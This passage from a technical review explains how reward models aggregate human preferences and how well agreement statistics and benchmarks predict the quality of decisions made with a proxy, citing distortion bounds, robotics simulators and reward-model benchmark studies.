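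The labellers also didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and actual payments. If people exaggerate every amount by the same factor, the trade-offs stay the same, but exaggerating mainly on emotive topics would distort them. Each training pair also had only one labeller. In a small separate set where more than one person labelled each pair, they agreed about 67% of the time.

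*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated general priorities, such as accuracy or brevity, with their ratings of actual answers. The priorities had almost no relation to the ratings when the study measured an answer's qualities with simple properties of its text, but the relation was positive when it used other participants' impressions of the answer. A developer who turns stated priorities into a reward therefore also has to measure these qualities the way people perceive them.

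### Choosing answers across prompts

Some uses need scores that are comparable between prompts in a different sense. Developers often use a reward model to filter training data, for example by keeping the 30% of answers with the highest scores across all prompts. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, and here that constant matters because it can move the prompt's answers into or out of the selection.

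*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt, while another also learned each prompt's average rating. With 1.7 billion parameters, the first version correctly ordered 76.1% of pairs within prompts, compared with 75.3% for the second. But the 30% of answers it scored highest across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower than the second version's top 30%.

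They also tested six existing reward models by subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. Before the subtraction, the answers the models selected had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise comparisons, so its scores contained useful information about differences between prompts even though the training objective didn't require it.

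### When a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

Weighing one person against another, even for a single prompt, raises the same difficulty as weighing one prompt against another for a single developer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, but this information is extremely valuable to the low-income minority.

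Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 unit of utility when the answer mentions the grants, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning them raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer without the grants wins 80% of the comparisons, and a reward model gives it the higher score.

Noise in people's choices helps, but not enough in this case. If each student follows the Bradley–Terry model, the high-income students choose the answer without the grants only 73% of the time, because they care little, and the low-income students almost always choose the other answer. The answer without the grants still wins 58% of all comparisons. If the majority's loss were 0.5 instead of 1, that answer would win just under half of the comparisons, and the fitted order would be right.

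### Why pooled comparisons act like a Borda count

When a developer fits one utility function to comparisons from many people, the result can rank answers by their average win rate, or Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, because if the prediction were too low, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate.

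The proof assumes unlimited data, a separate score for each answer, and that the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A real reward model computes scores from shared features, so the result may not hold. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that a reward model with linear features can sometimes rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same weights, and the other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one.

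Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people compare answers without error, an answer's Borda count is roughly its average percentile in their individual rankings. A person's favourite answer gets the same credit whether that person loves it or only slightly prefers it. The Borda order matches the order of average utility if people's differences from the average are random, independent and equally spread for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition, because people differ much more about the answer that mentions the grants. No method can always recover the order of average utilities from error-free comparisons by anonymous people.

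Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Maximizing average utility is also only one reasonable aim. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but many would consider the first fairer.

The same problem arises when a dataset mixes judgements made for different reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the comparisons about harm scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, but one trained on both kinds did so 25% of the time. They then trained a model to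 predict a range of utilities for each answer and used the low end as the score. This reduced the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the loss can get. They define distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user chooses between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the utility gap multiplied by a number k. A higher k means fewer mistakes. If each user makes only one comparison, then even with unlimited users, no method can guarantee a distortion below

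(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning, the equilibrium method of Munos and colleagues, reaches this limit.

The Borda count does worse. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above. Alipour and Goyal proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) that it is also at most twice the expression, which is the lower limit when k is above about 3.8. The table uses the lower of the two limits and assumes that all pairs are equally common.

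| k | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Distortion gets worse as people make fewer mistakes, because error-free choices don't show how strongly anyone cares. Suppose k is 10 and about 4.8% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. This majority is nearly indifferent, so it picks A 47.5% of the time against any other answer, and the minority's votes bring A's share up to exactly half. Every pair of answers is then tied, so the data doesn't distinguish A from the others, even though A's average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other answer.

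These limits describe the worst case without a KL constraint. With one, the distortion of a policy trained on a Bradley–Terry reward can grow exponentially with k. This can happen if most comparisons involve an answer the policy almost never gives. The fitted scores then mainly reflect how the other answers do against that one, and can misrank the answers the policy does give. Nash learning has the same guarantee with or without the constraint.

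Losses can be much smaller for ordinary preferences, especially if the system knows something about its users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a version of Nash learning that gives different answers to different groups, even when the groups overlap. The paper tests it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, the distortion was 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 for the new method. In the grant example, a chatbot that knew students' family incomes could mention the grants only to those who need them. But if knowing people's groups doesn't help predict their preferences, the worst-case limit is the same as before.

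### Getting more out of comparisons

Comparisons remain attractive because people find comparing options easier than giving numbers, and they do it more consistently. If the noise model is right and one person answers enough independent questions, that person's utilities can be recovered from how often they choose each option over the others, and the distortion falls to 1. This would take far more answers than most annotators give.

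A second comparison from each person can help show how strong their preferences are. If an answer wins half of its comparisons, people may be indifferent, or they may be split between strong opposing preferences. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but people with strong preferences answer related questions more consistently than people who hardly care. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also be enough. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also proposes measuring the strength of a preference by the consistency of a person's attitude, and argues that many annotations express no genuine preference.

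Graded answers are another compromise between choices and payments. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* extends reward modelling to labels such as "tied" and "slightly better", which a yes-or-no choice can't record. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises common ways of using these labels, such as adding a fixed margin for each grade, because they lack a model of how people choose a grade. It instead uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, and reports better results on several benchmarks.

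Developers can also record how long people take to decide, since a quick choice often means a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses relative response times to infer preference strength. It recovered the sizes of utility gaps better than the Bradley–Terry model and predicted new choices more accurately. The advantage was largest when response times reflected preference strength exactly and shrank as the times became noisier.

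## How much does reported agreement say about the decisions made with a proxy?

Developers rarely know how much utility they lose by following a proxy. They usually have one number for how well it agrees with the truth on some test data, such as a correlation or the share of pairs it orders correctly. If they already use a reward model to choose among answers, they want to estimate from this number how much worse its choices are than the best answers. If they are still choosing among reward models, they want to know whether the one with the highest benchmark score will also give the best results.

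Reported agreement between a proxy and the true ranking can be a poor guide to the decisions made with that proxy. If alternatives A to D have true utilities 10, 9, 2 and 0, swapping C and D lowers rank accuracy as much as swapping A and B, but only swapping A and B lowers the true utility of the top-ranked alternative, from 10 to 9.

### The largest loss a reported number allows

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much a choice made with a proxy could lose when only the reported agreement is known. The setting has K candidates and T tasks. The candidates could be control policies for a robot, which engineers test in a simulator before trying them on the real machine, or answers to a prompt, with each prompt as a task. One table holds the real outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another holds the proxy's scores.

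Developers can use the scores in two ways. In routing, they pick the top-scored candidate for each task, as best-of-N does for each prompt. In deployment, they use the candidate with the highest average score for every task. Regret is how much worse the real outcome is, on average, than with the best possible choice of the same kind.

A statistic's guarantee is the largest regret that any proxy with the reported value, or a better one, could cause. It is a worst case, not a forecast. The calculation searches over all possible tables of scores, and also over all possible tables of outcomes if the real outcomes aren't public. A guarantee of 1 means that the reported value doesn't rule out any amount of regret.

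### Why a high correlation can guarantee nothing

Researchers often report the correlation r between scores and outcomes over all candidates and tasks together. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores explain, and the remaining 1 − r² is error. The correlation fixes this share but not where the errors occur, so in the worst case they occur where they do the most damage.

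Suppose the best candidate on a task beats another by g. The cheapest way to make the proxy pick the wrong one is to move both scores to the midpoint, which adds 2 × (g/2)² = g²/2 to the squared error. Doing this on every task costs Tg²/2. The total variation of KT outcomes between 0 and 1 is at most KT/4, so the allowance is at most KT(1 − r²)/4. Hence

g ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2)

The allowance grows with the number of candidates, K, but two wrong scores are still enough to cause a wrong pick. At a correlation of 0.9, this limit is 0.69 for five candidates and exceeds 1 for eleven. A more exact calculation shows that a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing when there are fifteen or more candidates. A correlation of r can guarantee something only if K is below about 2.92/(1 − r²).

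A proxy can correlate strongly with real outcomes and still lead to bad decisions. In an example with fifteen candidates, 60% of the tasks are hard and only one candidate succeeds on each, while the other 40% are easy and all but one succeed. The proxy gives every candidate 0.93 on the easy tasks. On the hard tasks it gives 0.5 to the successful candidate and to one of the failures, and 0 to the rest. Its correlation with the real outcomes is 0.90, mostly because it scores candidates higher on easy tasks. If it also scores one failing candidate slightly above all the others on every task, routing each task to the top-scoring candidate picks a failure every time, although a success was always available.

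Viola's title refers to an old case of the same problem. John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven robotics papers, and none of them guarantees routing within five percentage points of the best. The highest, 0.995, still allows a loss of 14.4 points.

### Counting misordered pairs or weighing them

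Pairwise accuracy, which is rank accuracy within each task, ignores how easy the tasks are. Its guarantee is still weak. A wrong pick requires only one misordered pair out of the K(K − 1)/2 on a task, and it can cost the full range of outcomes. The largest regret that an accuracy of A allows is therefore

(1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2

or 1 if this is larger. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.05 takes an accuracy of 99.5% with five candidates and 99.99% with 32.

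Robotics researchers also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weighs ranking mistakes by the true gap between the candidates. For each candidate on each task, they take the largest true gap between it and any other candidate that the proxy ranks on the wrong side of it, or 0 if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these values over all candidates and tasks.

If the proxy's pick on a task is wrong, it has misordered the pick and the best candidate, so both have a gap at least as large as the regret. Averaging over K candidates gives

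regret ≤ K × MMRV / 2

provided that the proxy has a single top score on every task. With ties at the top, the limit is twice as high. The table applies this to the four alternatives, in their own units.

| Proxy's mistake | Pairs in the right order | MMRV | Largest loss the MMRV allows | Actual loss of the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps A and B | 5 of 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Swaps B and C | 5 of 6 | 3.5 | 7 | 0 |
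| Swaps C and D | 5 of 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The limit holds in every row, but only the proxy with the lowest MMRV loses anything. The MMRV weights a mistake by its size, regardless of whether it affects the top choice, so a low value is reassuring, but a proxy with a high value may still get the top choice right.

On published data, the MMRV usually gives a tighter guarantee than the correlation. Viola found eleven comparisons, mostly of robot simulators, for which both tables were public. With the real outcomes known, the MMRV's guarantee for routing was tighter in all eleven, by a median factor of 2.9 in the ten where it was above zero. This does not always hold, because one can construct tables where the correlation gives the tighter guarantee.

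### The right order on every task, the wrong policy overall

Statistics that compare candidates only within tasks can't guarantee much about deployment. In one of Viola's examples, a proxy orders three policies correctly on each of three tasks, so its MMRV is 0, but the policy with the highest average proxy score is the worst of the three, and deploying it loses 20 percentage points. The following numbers give the same result.

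| Policy | Real success on tasks 1, 2, 3 | Real average | Proxy score on tasks 1, 2, 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90%, 80%, 40% | 70% | 52, 52, 10 | 38 |
| Y | 50%, 40%, 60% | 50% | 50, 50, 90 | 63 |
| Z | 70%, 60%, 50% | 60% | 51, 51, 50 | 51 |

The proxy shrinks the large differences on tasks 1 and 2 to a couple of points and stretches the small differences on task 3. Neither change affects the order on any task, but together they put Y ahead overall. Even a proxy that orders the policies perfectly on every task can lead to the deployment of any policy that no other policy beats on all tasks. This is the same problem as with trade-offs between prompts.

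The correlation can limit the possible loss from deployment more tightly than MMRV because it also depends on the levels of the scores. In tests of WorldGym, a learned simulator for robots, the published outcomes and a correlation of 0.785 together rule out any such loss. With the same outcomes, a perfect MMRV would still allow a loss of 52 points.

### The worst case and the usual case

Real proxies rarely make the most damaging mistakes possible, so Viola also tested how well each statistic ranks proxies by the regret they actually cause. One test used 14 reward models, including a baseline that scores answers by length, to pick the best of 32 answers on five benchmarks where correctness can be checked.

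By the worst-case calculation, almost none of the published numbers guaranteed anything about the decisions made with a proxy. With 32 answers, a correlation has to exceed 0.954 to provide a guarantee, and the highest was 0.473. The statistics were still informative, though. The measure of agreement below is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a statistic ranks the reward models exactly by their regret and 0 if there is no relationship.

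| Statistic | Median agreement with actual regret |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.86 |
| Average correlation within each question | 0.82 |
| MMRV | 0.66 |
| Correlation over all questions together | 0.64 |

Pairwise accuracy has a looser worst-case guarantee than the MMRV but was the better guide in practice. This is probably because every answer in this test was either correct or incorrect, so all misordered pairs have the same gap and weighting them by gap size adds nothing. The MMRV also uses only the largest gap for each answer, so an answer misordered in one pair counts as much as an answer misordered in fifteen.

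The results differ between fields. For metrics that grade machine translations, the medians were 0.56 for pairwise accuracy, 0.52 for the MMRV and 0.32 for the correlation. For formulas that predict which of 15,625 neural network designs will work well, the MMRV was useless, at −0.04. Engineers use these formulas to choose a shortlist. The best predictor of the loss from training only the top 100 designs was a measure of how good those designs were.

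Hubert Brogden showed in 1949 that when employers select job applicants by test score, the average gain in performance is proportional to the correlation between scores and performance, provided the two are jointly normal. Under the same assumption, if a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with answer quality within each prompt, using it for best-of-N achieves about half of the average gain that always picking the best answer would bring over picking at random.

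When a proxy is used to choose among answers to the same prompt, the relevant correlation is the one within prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a language model judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the top-scored answer captured 21% of the possible gain, much closer to the within-prompt figure. The judge's coarse scale also produced ties in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share captured from 21% to 61%.

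### Do benchmarks pick good reward models?

Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score adds another step where agreement can fail, because the score is itself a proxy for how useful the model will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning of this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each served in turn as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and ground truth. They then optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against each proxy, and compared the improvement in ground-truth reward with the improvement from optimising against the ground truth itself.

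Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. Reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. Accuracy alone also did not predict how over-optimisation varied between ground truths. There was almost none for some ground truths, while for others it occurred with nearly every proxy.

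How informative accuracy was also depended on the choice of test answers. For best-of-N, accuracy was most informative when the test pairs contrasted middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, which moves the policy further, pairs of good and middling answers were more informative. Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error was almost unrelated to the results of either method.

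*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes as the final test. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each model's preferences to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots. The best reward model raised the Arena score from 1178 to 1216. Four of the nine, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, lowered it slightly.

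The Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark includes 16,038 pairs of answers with human preferences. A reward model's accuracy on these pairs had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest kinds of prompt, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness anywhere. A reward model's skill at ranking 20 existing chatbots overall predicted almost nothing about those results. Averaging over thousands of prompts hides errors about the individual answers that training depends on.

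Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, were negatively correlated with the Arena results. However, the researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores may have differed too little to be useful. The study also tested only nine reward models, so the usual 95% confidence interval around the 0.77 correlation is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. It compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt type, so the best results are partly due to luck.

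*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared far more reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The study also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills. The models' average scores on the benchmark and on these tests had a correlation of 0.87.

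With 113 candidates, a correlation has to exceed 0.987 to guarantee anything about the loss from choosing the top scorer. By Brogden's rule, however, a correlation of 0.87 means that a developer who chooses the benchmark's top scorer for a similar use would on average get about 87% of the possible gain over a randomly chosen reward model. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-N, though any single choice could still turn out badly.

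Benchmark scores were a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low scores did produce worse policies. But those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, as long as they started from the same family of trained models as the policy. When a reward model started from a different model, such as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, the policy did much worse, even if the reward model was among the top scorers. The policy also did worse when its training prompts didn't match the reward model's. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of the best reward model and train their own version from a model related to their policy.

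Accuracy is least helpful when reward models are about equally accurate. In *R-Align* (2026), generative reward models were 73% to 76% accurate on one set of human preferences, and their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained on them. A stricter score, which also required sound reasons for the reward model's verdict, correlated at 0.95.

### A benchmark that finds the best but misranks the rest

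*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge what a particular user wants. Each test pairs two answers of good general quality, only one of which meets that user's needs. The best reward model scored 76% in its strongest subject area.

The researchers tested whether the benchmark predicts useful results by using six reward models with a small policy of half a billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two rival benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but with six reward models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The paper's claim that the benchmark strongly predicts downstream quality is therefore overstated.

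The researchers also report an NDCG of about 0.92 for both uses, but their version of NDCG gives so much weight to the top places that a random order of six reward models would score about 0.70 on average. The benchmark scored high because it correctly ranked internlm2-7b-reward first. It ranked internlm2-1_8b-reward last, although that model came second in both downstream tests.

In this experiment, no other reward model would have served a developer better than the benchmark's winner. But the runner-up did badly, coming fifth of six in best-of-16 and fourth in PPO, which would have hurt a developer who couldn't use the winner, for example because of its licence. The choice of reward model mattered more for PPO, where two of the six left the policy worse than it was before training.

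### What a report on a proxy should contain

Viola recommends publishing the tables of real outcomes and proxy scores, with the number of trials behind each outcome, so that readers can calculate the regret for their own decision. If the tables can't be published, the report should give the MMRV, the number of candidates, each candidate's average outcome and average score, and whether the proxy has a single top choice on every task. It should also state which decision the proxy is meant for. If it includes a correlation, it should specify whether the correlation was calculated within tasks or over all tasks together.

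The table extends this advice to the uses discussed so far.

| Use of the proxy | What to report |
|---|---|
| Picking one answer per prompt | The share of the possible gain captured at the intended N, accuracy within prompts, and the share of ties |
| Choosing one policy for all tasks | Each policy's average real outcome and average score |
| Training a policy | Accuracy and reward variance on that policy's own answers, the reward model's lineage and training prompts, and the true reward at several points in a trial run |
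| Setting bids, prices or thresholds | Calibration error among the items that reach that stage |
| Weighing gains on some prompts against losses on others | How well the predicted gaps match people's judgements of importance across prompts |
| Choosing a proxy from a benchmark | The number of proxies compared, the loss from taking the top one, and the policy and training method behind the results |

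For training, the harm-aware accuracy of Shang and colleagues is a useful addition, but none of these measures replaces the trial run.

A reader may also have fewer candidates to choose from than the report covered. In one comparison, using SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, to choose among all six policies lost only 1.7 points per task compared with choosing the best policy. With the least favourable pair of policies on each task, the loss would have been 14.2 points. Readers can check how much they might lose if the report publishes its tables, or at least the largest true gap between two candidates that the proxy ranks in the wrong order on each task.

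The real outcomes are also uncertain. Four of the robot experiments that Viola examined report their trial counts, some as low as ten per policy and task. If each true success rate could lie anywhere within its 95% confidence interval, in all four experiments even a perfect proxy could not guarantee choosing a policy within five points of the best.
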